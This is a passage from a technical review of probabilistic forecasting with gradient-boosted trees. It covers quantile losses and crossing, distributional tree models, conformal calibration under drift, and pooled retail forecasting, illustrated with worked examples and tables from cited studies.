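Uneven curvature can also make joint forecasts cross. Suppose a leaf has one case, whose outcome is just below the 95% forecast and far above the 85% forecast. The 85% forecast has the larger gradient and the smaller curvature, so its update can move it above the 95% forecast.

The Huber version has a different bias. It replaces the kink with a parabola inside a band around zero and leaves the loss straight outside it, where the curvature is still zero. Sluijterman and colleagues found that the Huber version needs a large penalty λ to converge, which turns training into slow gradient descent. As the band widens, the loss becomes a squared error with unequal weights on the two sides, and the value that minimises it lies closer to the middle of the distribution than the quantile does. For a normal outcome, the 5% and 95% forecasts would in the limit contain 75% of outcomes instead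 of 90%. In Yao and Franklin's simulations, the coverage of the Huber intervals fell from 82% with a narrow band to 69% with a wide one.

Nespoli and Medici object that no smoothed loss has the τ-quantile as its minimiser for every distribution, and that narrowing the smoothing only brings back the original problem. They propose using the smooth loss to choose the splits, then refitting each leaf with the exact quantile of its errors. This keeps the extra information about the size of the errors and removes the bias from the leaf values.

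### Crossing and accuracy on wildfire smoke

Yao and Franklin tested these losses on concentrations of fine particles in the air, which jump when wildfire smoke arrives. Their simulated data had 50 sites with occasional spikes, driven by three of 15 inputs. The real data came from 53 monitors in northern California in 2018, a year of severe fires, with 21 inputs including the previous five days' readings. They left out one site at a time and predicted it from the others, so they tested prediction at new places, not for later dates. They counted a case as crossed if the predicted quantiles at any two neighbouring levels were out of order. The table shows the results on the real data.

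| Loss | Smoothing | CRPS, separate trees | Crossing, separate trees | CRPS, joint trees | Crossing, joint trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost's own | none | 1.33 | 36% | 1.18 | 22% |
| Arctan | 0.1 | 1.20 | 29% | 1.20 | 2% |
| Arctan | 1.0 | 2.85 | 1% | 2.85 | 0% |
| Huber | 0.1 | 2.60 | 97% | 2.65 | 75% |
| Huber | 1.0 | 1.22 | 36% | 1.21 | 4% |
| Convolution, normal | 0.1 | 2.32 | 84% | 2.53 | 57% |
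| Convolution, normal | 0.5 | 1.37 | 5% | 1.36 | 0% |

Yao and Franklin write that the smoothed methods achieved lower CRPS on these data. Their table contradicts this for joint trees, where XGBoost's own loss has the lowest CRPS, 1.18, though 22% of its forecasts cross. The convolution losses do beat the Huber and arctan losses at a smoothing of 0.5, which is the example they give. With separate trees, the claim holds for some settings, since the arctan loss scores 1.20 against 1.33.

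A forecast can cross often and still score well because each crossing worsens the score by only the gap between the levels times the size of the overlap. Yao and Franklin computed CRPS without sorting first. Sorting would remove the default's crossings and probably lower its CRPS a little more. On this evidence, the best choices are joint trees with either XGBoost's own loss followed by sorting or a lightly smoothed arctan loss. The difference between 1.18 and 1.20 is too small to decide between them.

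The results on simulated data were similar. With light smoothing, the mean CRPS was between 2.71 and 2.79 for every loss. Joint training cut the crossing rate of the arctan loss from 19% to 1%, and of the normal convolution loss from 43% to 3%. The rate for XGBoost's own loss only fell from 13% to 12%, so sharing splits isn't always enough without some curvature.

All the methods used the same tree settings, which Yao and Franklin had tuned for squared error. This isolates the effect of the loss, but each loss might perform better with other settings.

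### Between the levels

Even when the quantile forecasts are in order, they are only a list of points. The usual way to fill the gaps is to draw straight lines between neighbouring quantiles. If the shop's median is 100 and its 90% quantile is 120, this gives a 70% probability of sales of 110 or fewer, whereas a normal distribution with the same two quantiles would give 74%. The interpolation error shrinks as the quantile levels get closer together, which is a reason to forecast many of them.

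Yao and Franklin sorted the predicted quantiles and joined them with straight lines to estimate the chance that fine particles would exceed 35 micrograms per cubic metre, the US daily standard. Across all sites, the monitors recorded 736 days above that level. Summing the forecast probabilities gave 672 days with XGBoost's own loss and 747 with the normal convolution loss, which also gave more accurate probabilities for individual cases. So the loss with the best CRPS wasn't the best for predicting exceedances. A classifier trained directly on whether the level exceeded 35 predicted 1,344 days.

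Linear interpolation between quantiles stops at the outermost levels. If these are 5% and 95%, it leaves a tenth of the probability unassigned. Chapelle and colleagues rescale the distribution between the outermost quantiles so that it holds all the probability, then smooth it with a double-exponential kernel, which extends it into the tails. They choose the amount of smoothing by cross-validation on the logarithmic score and use the same amount for every case, so the tails reflect a convenient shape more than anything the trees learned about extreme outcomes.

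### Models that predict a whole distribution

Other methods avoid crossing by construction because they never forecast the levels separately.

**Quantile regression forests**, which Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2006, modify the random forest. A random forest grows hundreds of trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. Meinshausen's version keeps all the training outcomes in each leaf instead of only their average. For a new week, each tree assigns equal weights, summing to one, to the past weeks in the leaf where the new week falls. Averaging these weights over all trees gives every past week a final weight, and the forecaster reads any quantile off the weighted outcomes.

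The method assumes no particular shape of distribution, but no forecast can exceed the largest outcome in the training data. The original version chooses splits that separate groups with different means. If temperature changes the spread of electricity demand but not its mean, this criterion does not favor splitting on temperature. Distributional random forests, a later variant, choose splits that separate groups with different distributions.

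Chapelle and colleagues compared their method with that variant and two other estimators on ten medical data sets of 97 to 5,875 cases. Their method had the lowest or second-lowest CRPS on nine of them, though the margins were often small. It beat the forest by the most on prostate data (0.400 against 0.561) and obstetrics data (0.174 against 0.247). It also beat the forest on Parkinson's disease recordings (0.055 against 0.075), but these recordings come from only 42 patients. A random split puts the same patients in the training and test data, so that score partly measures how well the trees recognise a patient. The study did not include plain linear quantile regression.

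**Boosting the parameters of a distribution** requires choosing a family first, such as the normal. The trees then predict its parameters, with one sum of trees for the normal's mean and another for its standard deviation. NGBoost (Duan et al., 2020) uses the natural gradient, which adjusts for the scale of each parameter. The ordinary gradient for the mean is the error divided by the variance, so cases with high predicted variance have little influence. The natural gradient multiplies this by the variance, leaving the plain error. XGBoostLSS, by Alexander März, fits the parameters with XGBoost and offers many families, including count distributions that suit sales data.

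Assuming a distribution family can make quantile estimates more precise when the assumption is right. For a simple random sample of normal outcomes, reading the 95% quantile directly off the data gives an estimate with 1.9 times the variance of one that uses the normal formula. At the 99% level the ratio is 3.8. When the assumption is wrong, the estimated quantiles can be far off. If sales follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10, a normal distribution with the right mean and standard deviation puts the 10% quantile at −2.8 and the 99% quantile at 33, while the true values are 1.1 and 46.

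Friedman (2020), in *Predicting Regression Probability Distributions with Imperfect Data Through Optimal Transformations*, tries to get the benefit with a weaker assumption. His method uses boosting to estimate a centre and a spread, and also learns an increasing transformation of the outcome that makes the errors fit a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal. On about 39,800 news articles, the logarithm of the number of shares fitted this distribution poorly, but after the learned transformation the errors matched it closely in all nine groups he checked. For a data set of song release years, he also had to allow different spreads above and below the centre.

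He warns that if the trees overfit the centre, the training errors look too small and the forecast distribution is much too narrow. He also writes that, compared with this method, boosting each quantile is useful when the assumptions are badly wrong but can lose accuracy when they hold.

**PGBM** produces a distribution from a single ordinary boosted model. Sprangers, Schelter and de Rijke (2021), in *Probabilistic Gradient Boosting Machines for Large-Scale Probabilistic Regression*, treat each leaf value as a random variable and store its variance, estimated from the gradients in the leaf. The algorithm sums these variances across trees, adjusting for the correlation ρ between each tree and the sum of the earlier ones. The forecaster chooses the distribution family after training and can try another without training new trees.

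The width of the forecast depends heavily on ρ. By the update rule, if every leaf has a standard deviation σ, the forecast's standard deviation settles near σν/(2ρ) after enough trees, where ν is the learning rate. With ν = 0.1, this is σ when ρ = 0.05 and 2σ when ρ = 0.025. Forecasters therefore need to tune ρ on held-out data. Sprangers and colleagues consider this an advantage because it doesn't require retraining. They report accuracy comparable to the best existing methods on 11 data sets, and much faster training on large ones.

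### Tails beyond the data

None of these methods learns much about outcomes rarer than those in the training data. With 1,000 cases, only one outcome should lie above the 99.9% quantile. In Yao and Franklin's simulation, there were 386 true exceedances when the threshold was raised from 35 to 50 micrograms, but every quantile method predicted more than 1,000.

*Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues, 2021) combines trees with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large events. By a theorem from the 1970s, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution for most common distributions of the outcome. The generalized Pareto distribution has a scale σ and a shape γ. A positive γ means a heavy tail, zero means a tail like the normal's, and a negative γ means the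 outcome has an upper limit.

Their method works in two stages. A quantile regression forest or a similar method forecasts a moderately high quantile, at level τ₀, which serves as the threshold for each case. Boosting then fits σ and γ to the excesses above it, with one sequence of trees for each parameter and the likelihood of the Pareto distribution in place of the pinball loss. The extreme quantile follows from

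$$q_\tau(x)\approx q_{\tau_0}(x)+\sigma(x)\,\frac{\left(\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau_0}\right)^{-\gamma(x)}-1}{\gamma(x)}.$$

Suppose the shop's 90% quantile is 120 and σ is 10. The table shows how much the forecast depends on the shape.

| Shape γ | 99% quantile | 99.9% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 138 | 150 |
| 0 | 143 | 166 |
| 0.2 | 149 | 196 |

The three tails are close at 99% and far apart at 99.9%, where there is almost no data to distinguish them. The method therefore relies on the Pareto approximation holding above the threshold for every combination of inputs. Velthoen and colleagues have no proof that their boosting algorithm converges to the right answer, because the Pareto likelihood isn't convex. They tune the trees on the likelihood, since the pinball loss is little use at levels where hardly any outcomes lie above the forecast.

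In their simulations, the method beat quantile forests that don't extrapolate and extreme-value models with simpler formulas for σ and γ. The advantage was largest with many inputs and complicated relationships. They also applied it to daily rainfall in the Netherlands, using weather model output as inputs, and found that the heaviness of the tail changed with the season, which a model with a single shape for the whole year would miss.

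## Calibration of boosted quantiles and how it is corrected

Boosted quantiles can be miscalibrated even when they are in the right order. In scikit-learn's example of a 90% interval, the developers tuned the 5% and 95% models by cross-validation on the pinball loss, as most guides advise. The interval covered 90.3% of the 750 training cases but only 79.6% of the 250 test cases. Resampling the test cases gave coverage of 73.8% to 84.4%, so the shortfall probably isn't due to an unlucky test set.

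### Why boosted quantiles miss their level

**Fitting the noise.** The leaf refit is the most likely cause in that example. Each tree sets its leaf values to the τ-quantile of the training errors, so about the right share of training outcomes falls below the forecast whether or not the tree has found a real pattern. A split might isolate 20 weeks in which the shop's sales happened to be high. The refit then raises the forecast for similar weeks, but the next one has ordinary sales. Elsewhere the trees lower the forecast for weeks that were quiet by chance.

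The raised and lowered forecasts don't cancel, for the same reason that slope errors don't cancel in a linear model: more outcomes lie just below a high quantile than just above it. If the noise is normal and the forecast misses the true quantile by a random amount whose standard deviation is s times that of the noise, the coverage of new outcomes is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\tau}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}\right),$$

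where Φ is the normal distribution function and z_τ its τ-quantile. With s = 0.5 a nominal 90% interval covers 86% of new outcomes, and with s = 1 it covers 76%. By this formula s would have to be about 0.8 to explain scikit-learn's 79.6%. (The noise in that example is skewed, so this is only a rough guide.)

A quantile taken from a leaf with few cases is biased, even without a search for splits. If the leaf's n errors are independent draws from one distribution, a new draw is equally likely to land in any of the n+1 gaps around them. It therefore falls at or below the k-th smallest error with probability k/(n+1). The table gives the resulting coverage when the refit uses the smallest error with at least a share τ of the leaf's errors at or below it.

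| Cases in the leaf | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85.7% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 89.1% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 500 | 89.8% | 94.8% | 98.8% |

At the 99% level, outcomes exceed the quantile estimated from a 20-case leaf nearly five times as often as they should. Velthoen and colleagues give a useful measure, n(1−τ), the number of cases expected above the quantile. Ordinary quantile regression works when this number is large and becomes strongly biased when it isn't. For 20 cases at the 99% level, it is 0.2. A small learning rate reduces the problem.

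Boosting starts every forecast at the overall quantile, so stopping too early leaves the forecasts close to that value. This error is harder to spot because overall coverage can still be correct. In the earlier example with 20 cases, the 90% forecasts after ten trees were 11.44 and 17.30. They cover all ten outcomes in one group and eight of ten in the other, so overall coverage is exactly 90%. Extreme quantile levels are more prone to this error because few outcomes inform the stopping rule there and boosting is slow to correct forecasts that are too high.

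The data may also drift, so that the future differs from the training period. If the outcome is normal and its mean moves by one standard deviation, an 80% interval covers 60% of new outcomes. If instead the standard deviation grows by half, the interval covers 61%. Drift affects linear models too, but trees also can't follow a trend beyond the training range. A random test sample won't reveal drift, since it comes from the same period as the training data.

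### Accuracy and coverage as the trees grow

The best evidence on the drawbacks of larger trees comes from Oreshkin, Tavker and Efimov (2025). Their paper, *Probabilistic Pretraining for Neural Regression*, proposes a neural network that learns from many data sets at once and compares it with tuned versions of LightGBM, XGBoost and CatBoost. Their 101 public data sets have 488 to 20,000 cases each and cover subjects such as house prices, wind and wine. They scaled every outcome to run from 0 to 10 and used 80% of each data set for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They computed CRPS by averaging over 200 randomly drawn quantile levels.

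LightGBM was trained in two versions, both with a separate model for each quantile level. The "global" version pools all 101 data sets and leaves an input blank wherever a data set doesn't have it. The "local" version trains on each data set alone. The table shows the runs without a depth limit, all with a learning rate of 0.05.

| Training | Leaves per tree | CRPS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
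| Global | 10 | 0.804 | 95.2% |
| Global | 20 | 0.566 | 95.4% |
| Global | 40 | 0.426 | 94.8% |
| Global | 100 | 0.342 | 93.3% |
| Global | 200 | 0.320 | 92.3% |
| Global | 400 | 0.305 | 90.9% |
| Local | 5 | 0.319 | 90.6% |
| Local | 10 | 0.301 | 88.9% |
| Local | 20 | 0.289 | 86.5% |
| Local | 50 | 0.278 | 82.6% |

As the trees in the global model grow from 10 to 400 leaves, CRPS falls by 62%, but the share of outcomes outside the 95% interval nearly doubles, from 4.8% to 9.1%. I wouldn't read too much into the size of the CRPS gain, because a ten-leaf tree can hardly separate 101 data sets, and much of the improvement probably comes from learning which data set a row belongs to. The ten-leaf model also gets its good coverage from very wide intervals.

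The local runs are closer to what a forecaster would do, and their coverage is worse. Even with five leaves per tree, the 95% intervals cover only 90.6% of outcomes, and with 50 leaves they miss more than one in six. LightGBM's default of 31 leaves falls between the leaf counts in the last two rows. Since every data set appears in both the training and test data, drift is unlikely to explain much of the undercoverage.

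CRPS can improve while the tail quantiles get worse, because they contribute little to the score. For a normal outcome, the expected pinball loss of a correct 97.5% quantile is about a seventh of the median's. Tuning on CRPS alone therefore tends to select trees whose extreme quantiles are too close to the median.

XGBoost shows the same pattern in a more dramatic form. Among local models with a learning rate of 0.02, CRPS was best at depth 8 (0.294), where 95% intervals covered 82.3%. At depth 16 they covered 52.0%. With CatBoost at depth 7, raising the minimum leaf size from 50 to 200 cases lifted coverage from 87.2% to 89.9% and cost very little accuracy, with CRPS going from 0.272 to 0.277. (Both libraries fitted a few fixed levels and interpolated between them in straight lines. For bell-shaped outcomes that makes the intervals wider, so these figures may flatter them.)

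The choice of settings also affects the paper's main comparison. For local LightGBM, the paper's main result is a CRPS of 0.327 with 91.5% coverage, using trees of depth 2. These trees had the best coverage and the worst CRPS of all the local LightGBM settings tried. The neural network trained the same way had a CRPS of 0.267 with 94.9% coverage. Its CRPS is 18% lower than that of the depth-2 trees but only 4% lower than that of the 50-leaf version, which has very poor coverage.

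### Conformalized quantile regression

Smaller trees and bigger leaves reduce under-coverage but also reduce accuracy. An alternative is to let the trees fit well and then measure their errors on held-out data. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, does this with a coverage guarantee. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) applied it to quantile forecasts in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*. The procedure for a central interval with probability 1−α is as follows.

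1. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Fit the lower and upper quantile models on the training set, using any method.
3. For each calibration case, compute a score, which is the larger of (lower forecast − outcome) and (outcome − upper forecast). It is positive when the outcome falls outside the interval and negative when it falls inside.
4. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. Call it Q.
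5. For every new case, subtract Q from the lower forecast and add Q to the upper one.

Here is the shop's 80% interval on nine calibration weeks.

| Week | Lower forecast | Upper forecast | Sales | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 120 | 100 | −20 |
| 2 | 82 | 124 | 130 | 6 |
| 3 | 78 | 115 | 75 | 3 |
| 4 | 90 | 140 | 128 | −12 |
| 5 | 85 | 125 | 137 | 12 |
| 6 | 80 | 118 | 84 | −4 |
| 7 | 95 | 150 | 141 | −9 |
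| 8 | 75 | 112 | 110 | −2 |
| 9 | 88 | 130 | 104 | −16 |

The raw intervals contain sales in six of the nine weeks. With α = 0.2, k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest score is 6. A new forecast of 85 to 125 is therefore widened by 6 at each end, to 79 to 131. If the eighth smallest score had been −5, the interval would have shrunk to 90 to 120, so the method also corrects over-coverage.

The guarantee uses the same counting argument as the leaf table. If the nine scores and the new week's score are exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. The corrected interval contains the new outcome exactly when that rank is 8 or lower, which happens 80% of the time. In general, coverage is at least 1−α and, if no two scores tie, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). These bounds hold for any distribution and any quantile model, however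 inaccurate. Ties can push coverage higher. The corrected forests of Romano and colleagues over-covered on two data sets of Facebook comment counts, and sales in whole units could cause the same problem.

The 80% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set can be higher or lower. The true coverage of the corrected interval typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points with nine calibration weeks, 4 points with 100 weeks, and just over 1 point with 1,000. More extreme levels also require more calibration cases, with a minimum of 19 for a 95% interval. With fewer, the formula requires a score larger than any in the calibration set, and only an infinitely wide interval guarantees 95% coverage.

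The correction applies to the interval as a whole, so one end may still miss too often. This matters to the shop because it orders the 90% quantile and doesn't use the lower end. Romano and colleagues therefore also give a version that corrects each end separately. On the nine weeks above, it moves the upper end up by 12 and the lower end down by 3, giving 82 to 137 instead of 79 to 131. This version gives wider intervals. In their experiments, average width rose from 1.40 to 1.58 for neural networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 for forests.

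Those experiments used eleven data sets, with 20 random splits of each, and a target of 90%. The researchers divided each outcome by its average size, so the widths are comparable across data sets.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, same margin for every case | 90.03% | 3.06 |
| Random forest, same margin for every case | 89.99% | 2.24 |
| Quantile regression forest, uncorrected | 92.62% | 2.23 |
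| Quantile regression forest, corrected | 90.33% | 1.41 |
| Quantile neural network, uncorrected | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Quantile neural network, corrected | 90.05% | 1.40 |

The forest's intervals shrank from 2.23 to 1.41 partly because Romano and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the corrected forest's target quantile levels, which ended up closer together than 5% and 95%. The correction then restores the coverage that would be lost by using closer levels. They tested neither boosted trees nor linear quantile regression.

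The forecaster must decide how much data to hold back. Sesia and Candès (2019) studied this choice in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, and Dutot and colleagues cite them for a rule of thumb of about 25%. Sesia and Candès also found that the method of Romano and colleagues usually gives tighter intervals than a rival method that combines the same two ideas.

Correcting several intervals separately can bring back quantile crossing. For example, if a 50% interval of 95 to 110 is widened by 10 on each side, it becomes 85 to 120. If an 80% interval of 82 to 122 is narrowed by 3 on each side, it becomes 85 to 119, which is narrower than the 50% interval. Sorting the corrected quantiles restores their order.

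### Corrections that follow drifting data

Time series usually violate exchangeability. If electricity prices doubled last month, last year's forecast errors are a poor guide to tomorrow's. Forecasters at least use a calibration set later than the training set, and move both forward as new outcomes arrive. But a model fitted only on the older data still has to forecast both the calibration days and tomorrow, and by tomorrow it may be very out of date.

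Dutot and colleagues propose a method they call OSSCP-horizon, which refits the model for each calibration day on the data just before it. Each calibration error then comes from a one-day-ahead forecast, like the forecast for tomorrow. This requires many fits, but a forecaster who already retrains every day can store each day's score. The method has no theoretical guarantee when the data are not exchangeable.

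Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, does have one. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working value α_t and updates it after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next interval uses roughly the 94.5% quantile of the scores instead of the 90% quantile. A hit raises α_t by only 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss.

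Over T forecasts, the average coverage differs from the target by at most 2/(γT) for any sequence of data. This holds because the number of misses minus the expected number equals the total fall in α_t divided by γ, and α_t cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. For a year of daily forecasts, the bound is 11 percentage points with γ = 0.05. With γ = 0.005 it is over 100 points, so it does not constrain the coverage.

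If γ is too large, the method can issue infinitely wide intervals. With γ = 0.05 and α_t starting at 0.1, three misses in a row push α_t below zero, and the next interval is infinite. Such intervals keep the long-run average coverage right but are useless to an electricity trader. A variant called AgACI avoids choosing γ by running the method with several values and averaging the resulting interval endpoints, with weights based on recent pinball loss.

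### What a correction leaves wrong

The one-sided correction adds the same amount to every forecast, almost exactly the τ-quantile of the errors on held-out data. This amounts to a leaf refit on that data, for a final tree with a single leaf and a learning rate of 1. Because the shift is the same in promotion weeks and ordinary weeks, it can't correct them separately. The shop's forecast that covers 99% of ordinary weeks and 54% of promotion weeks has the right overall coverage, so the correction would leave it almost unchanged.

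Bruninx, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting with Tree-Based Machine Learning and Weather Ensembles*, applied the correction to boosted quantiles for Belgian offshore wind farms, with 2023 as the calibration year and 2024 as the test year. Calibration after the correction varied with forecast wind speed. It was worst when the wind was too weak to start the turbines, and also poorer when it was strong enough for full power. They attribute this to the power curve, which bends sharply at both points. The other forecasting methods they tried had trouble at the same wind speeds.

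Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, used LightGBM quantiles to forecast traffic entering a network of nine junctions in Xuancheng, China, up to 15 minutes ahead. After calibration on five days of data, the 90% intervals covered 90.72% of outcomes over seven test days, but coverage fell to 75.66% in cases where actual demand exceeded the calibration period's 90th percentile.

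That drop does not by itself show a failure of conditional calibration, because the subset is defined by the outcome, and even a perfectly calibrated interval has low coverage on such a subset. If the inputs carried no information, the 5% of outcomes above the interval would all be among the top 10%, and coverage there would be 50%. Long and colleagues call coverage on this subset a diagnostic of tail errors, and point out that nobody could identify these cases when making the forecast. A fairer test would group cases by forecast demand.

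The natural remedy is to correct each group separately, which corresponds to adding a last tree with several leaves. As with any leaf, a group must be small enough for its errors to be alike and large enough to estimate a quantile. With 100 calibration weeks and a promotion one week in five, the correction for promotions is estimated from 20 weeks, and at the 90% level it is the second largest error in those weeks. *LoBoost* (2026) proposes taking the groups from the leaves of the boosted trees, which avoids fitting another model to find them, but the same tradeoff in group size remains.

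### French electricity prices in 2020 and 2021

Dutot and colleagues test most of this on French electricity prices during a period when the market changed sharply. Their test years include the first Covid-19 lockdown and the surge in gas and electricity prices that began in September 2021. They forecast the next day's prices before the market sets all 24 hourly prices at noon. They compared linear quantile regression, the lasso, an additive quantile model, a quantile regression forest and quantile boosting, for five hours of the day and for intervals with coverage above 60%. They retrained the models on rolling windows and present results for the longest window, about four years.

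Before September 2021, the forest and the additive model reached their nominal coverage, but the linear model, the lasso and quantile boosting fell short. The forest's success fits the results of Romano and colleagues, whose uncorrected forests tended to cover too much. After September 2021, none of the five models reached its nominal coverage. Rolling retraining widened the intervals, but prices rose and swung too fast for a four-year window to follow. The relationships were also changing. In separate point forecasts, the weight of gas, coal and oil prices grew and that of the expected load shrank.

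Dutot and colleagues found that quantile boosting under-covered, but a carefully tuned version might have done better. They chose the number of trees, the depth, the learning rate and the subsampling share using models of the mean, on data from 2019, and kept these settings for every quantile level. The LightGBM experiments suggest that settings that suit a mean can be far too aggressive for a 95% or 99% quantile.

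They present conformal corrections only for the linear model and the forest. They held back half of each training window for calibration, twice the commonly recommended share, because the correction had to keep up with changing prices.

| Correction | Before September 2021 | After September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling training and calibration sets | Both models miss the target | Both miss, and the forest gets worse than with no correction |
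| Calibration errors from refitted one-day-ahead models | Both reach the target, with better interval widths | The linear model's gap shrinks considerably; the forest returns to roughly its uncorrected level |
| AgACI | Less to gain | Coverage improves further but still falls short |

The plain rolling correction fails even in the calmer period and makes the forest worse in the turbulent one. Holding back half the data means the model is trained on old prices, and the correction can't make up for that.

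Dutot and colleagues also combined the models, using an online method that sets each model's weight daily for each interval end according to its past pinball losses. The best version combined AgACI-corrected forecasts from models trained on windows of several lengths. After September 2021, its intervals were narrower than those of a plain average of the same forecasts, with similar coverage. Its advantage over the next-best combination is uncertain, because they picked it after comparing the alternatives on the test period and the results varied a lot. However, combining clearly made coverage more robust to the price surge.

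In a version with a single window length, the combination at the 95% and 98% coverage levels put most of its weight on forests for the lower end of the interval and more on additive models for the upper end. Dutot and colleagues explain this by noting that additive and linear models can extrapolate, while forests and boosted trees handle interactions between inputs. A forest can't forecast above its largest training outcome, even when prices reach new highs. The combination also gave more weight at the upper end to versions that used less of the data for training and more for calibration, and did the reverse at the lower end. From about October 2021 the weights became nearly equal, since by then every model was performing badly.

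### Linear models and trees after correction

Correction removes most differences in overall coverage between models, because any corrected model reaches its target if the data are exchangeable. In the French study, correction helped the linear model much more than the forest, which needed little correction before September 2021 and gained little from it afterward. A forecaster who cares only about overall coverage therefore has less reason to choose a complicated model when a good correction is applied.

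Differences in sharpness mostly remain after correction. In the table from Romano and colleagues, ridge regression and the corrected quantile forest both cover about 90%, but the ridge intervals are more than twice as wide. Linear quantile regression would probably close part of that gap because, unlike the ridge intervals, its intervals can vary in width. It wouldn't help in the earlier example with two interacting inputs, where the linear forecast already has 90% coverage and a correction would not change it.

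Correction could even increase the advantage of trees. With 50 leaves, the local LightGBM models of Oreshkin and colleagues had their best CRPS but their worst coverage. A modeller who plans to correct the intervals can choose the settings with the best CRPS and repair the coverage later. Oreshkin and colleagues didn't try this, and Dutot and colleagues report no corrected results for boosting, so neither study shows how much trees would gain.

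Short series favour the linear model, because calibration uses data that could otherwise be used for training. With 100 weeks of data, LightGBM's minimum of 20 cases per leaf allows at most five leaves per tree, and holding back half the weeks reduces that to two. The linear model also loses accuracy when it trains on 50 weeks, but it can be calibrated without holding any back. Gibbs and colleagues obtain every leave-one-out check from a single linear programme, while the same check on boosted trees requires retraining them for each week left out.

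## Training one model on many series: retail sales and influenza

A hundred weeks of sales for one product are too few for boosted trees to learn much about prices, promotions and holidays together. But a shop with 1,000 products has 100,000 product-weeks over the same period, and a pooled model trains on all of them at once. This helps because the sales of many products change in similar ways around a holiday. Two of the best-known forecasting results for boosted trees relied on pooling, one on Walmart's sales and one on US influenza admissions.

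### What a pooled model shares

Pooling helps linear models too. By the under-coverage formula, if a linear model with 20 inputs trains on 100 weeks of one product, its 90% quantile covers only about 82% of new weeks. With 50 products in the training data, coverage rises to 89.8%, provided the products behave alike, but they often don't. If coffee buyers react strongly to a price cut and salt buyers hardly react, one shared price slope is wrong for both. A pooled tree model can split on the product before the price, so it can give coffee its own price response and still share the holiday effect across products.

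A pooled model can also be complicated and still have fewer parameters than a set of separate models. Separate linear models with 21 coefficients for each of Walmart's 30,490 product-store series would have about 640,000 coefficients in total, so a single model with half a million parameters would be simpler. In *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees*, Long, Bui and colleagues (2023) cite theoretical work in which Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman argue that pooling can work well even when the series are unrelated.

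Extreme quantiles benefit the most. A product with 1,941 days of history has fewer than ten days above its 99.5% quantile, and no tree could split ten days usefully. Nasios and Vogklis (2023), in *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting*, required at least 4,095 cases per leaf in a LightGBM model of the Walmart data. That would put about 20 cases above the 99.5% quantile in even the smallest leaf. (They used the setting for point forecasts, and the 20 cases would be worth less than 20 independent ones, since a storm can affect many products on the same day.)

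### Turning series into a table

Trees need a table in which each row represents a forecast that someone could have made in the past, with the inputs known on that date and the outcome that followed. Here are three rows for the shop.

| Product | Date of forecast | Weeks ahead | Last week's sales | Four-week average | Planned price | Holiday | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | March 1 | 1 | 110 | 104 | $4.00 | no | 98 |
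| Coffee | March 1 | 2 | 110 | 104 | $3.50 | no | 131 |
| Tea | March 1 | 1 | 12 | 15 | $2.80 | no | 14 |

The planned price and the holiday describe the week being forecast, but the model can use them as inputs because the shop knows them in advance. It cannot use that week's weather, which the shop does not yet know.

Forecasters give the model lags (sales one week ago, two weeks ago and so on) and rolling means and standard deviations as inputs. A linear model can form a four-week average by giving four weekly lags equal weights. A tree would need many splits to approximate it, so choosing inputs carefully matters more for trees. Nasios and Vogklis built about 80 inputs, including lags, rolling statistics, price history, holidays and the days on which each state allowed purchases with food assistance benefits.

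The model also needs input that identifies which series each row belongs to. With a few dozen series, each can have its own yes/no column. With thousands of products, forecasters can replace the product's name with its average past sales, but the average must exclude the days used for testing. A model without identity columns can still forecast sales of a product that was not in its training data, using the product's price and category.

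**Horizon.** A forecaster who needs several weeks can train one model per horizon, which for Walmart's 28 days and nine quantile levels means 252 models. Putting the horizon in the table as an input, as above, cuts this to nine. A third option is to forecast recursively, treating each day's forecast as if it had happened when forecasting the next. Nasios and Vogklis found this better for point forecasts, but feeding quantile forecasts back in gives the wrong quantiles. Suppose sales change each week by a normal random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% quantile for next week is 12.8 above this week's sales. Feeding that back in puts the quantile for the week after at 25.6 above instead of the correct 18.1, so it covers 96.5% of outcomes. By the fourth week it covers 99.5%. A recursive model has to simulate many possible sales paths and calculate the quantiles from them.

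Multiplying a whole input column by a constant leaves trees unchanged, but dividing each series by its own size changes them a lot. Suppose a leaf holds equal numbers of cases from a small product, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and a large one, whose errors have a standard deviation of 100. Refitting the leaf at the 90% level gives +84, which covers all of the small product's sales and 80% of the large one's, or 90% on average. The correct values are +1.3 and +128. The trees could separate the two products by splitting on recent sales, but a split used for size can't be used for anything else. Dividing each series by its typical level before training, then multiplying the forecasts by that level afterwards, avoids the problem.

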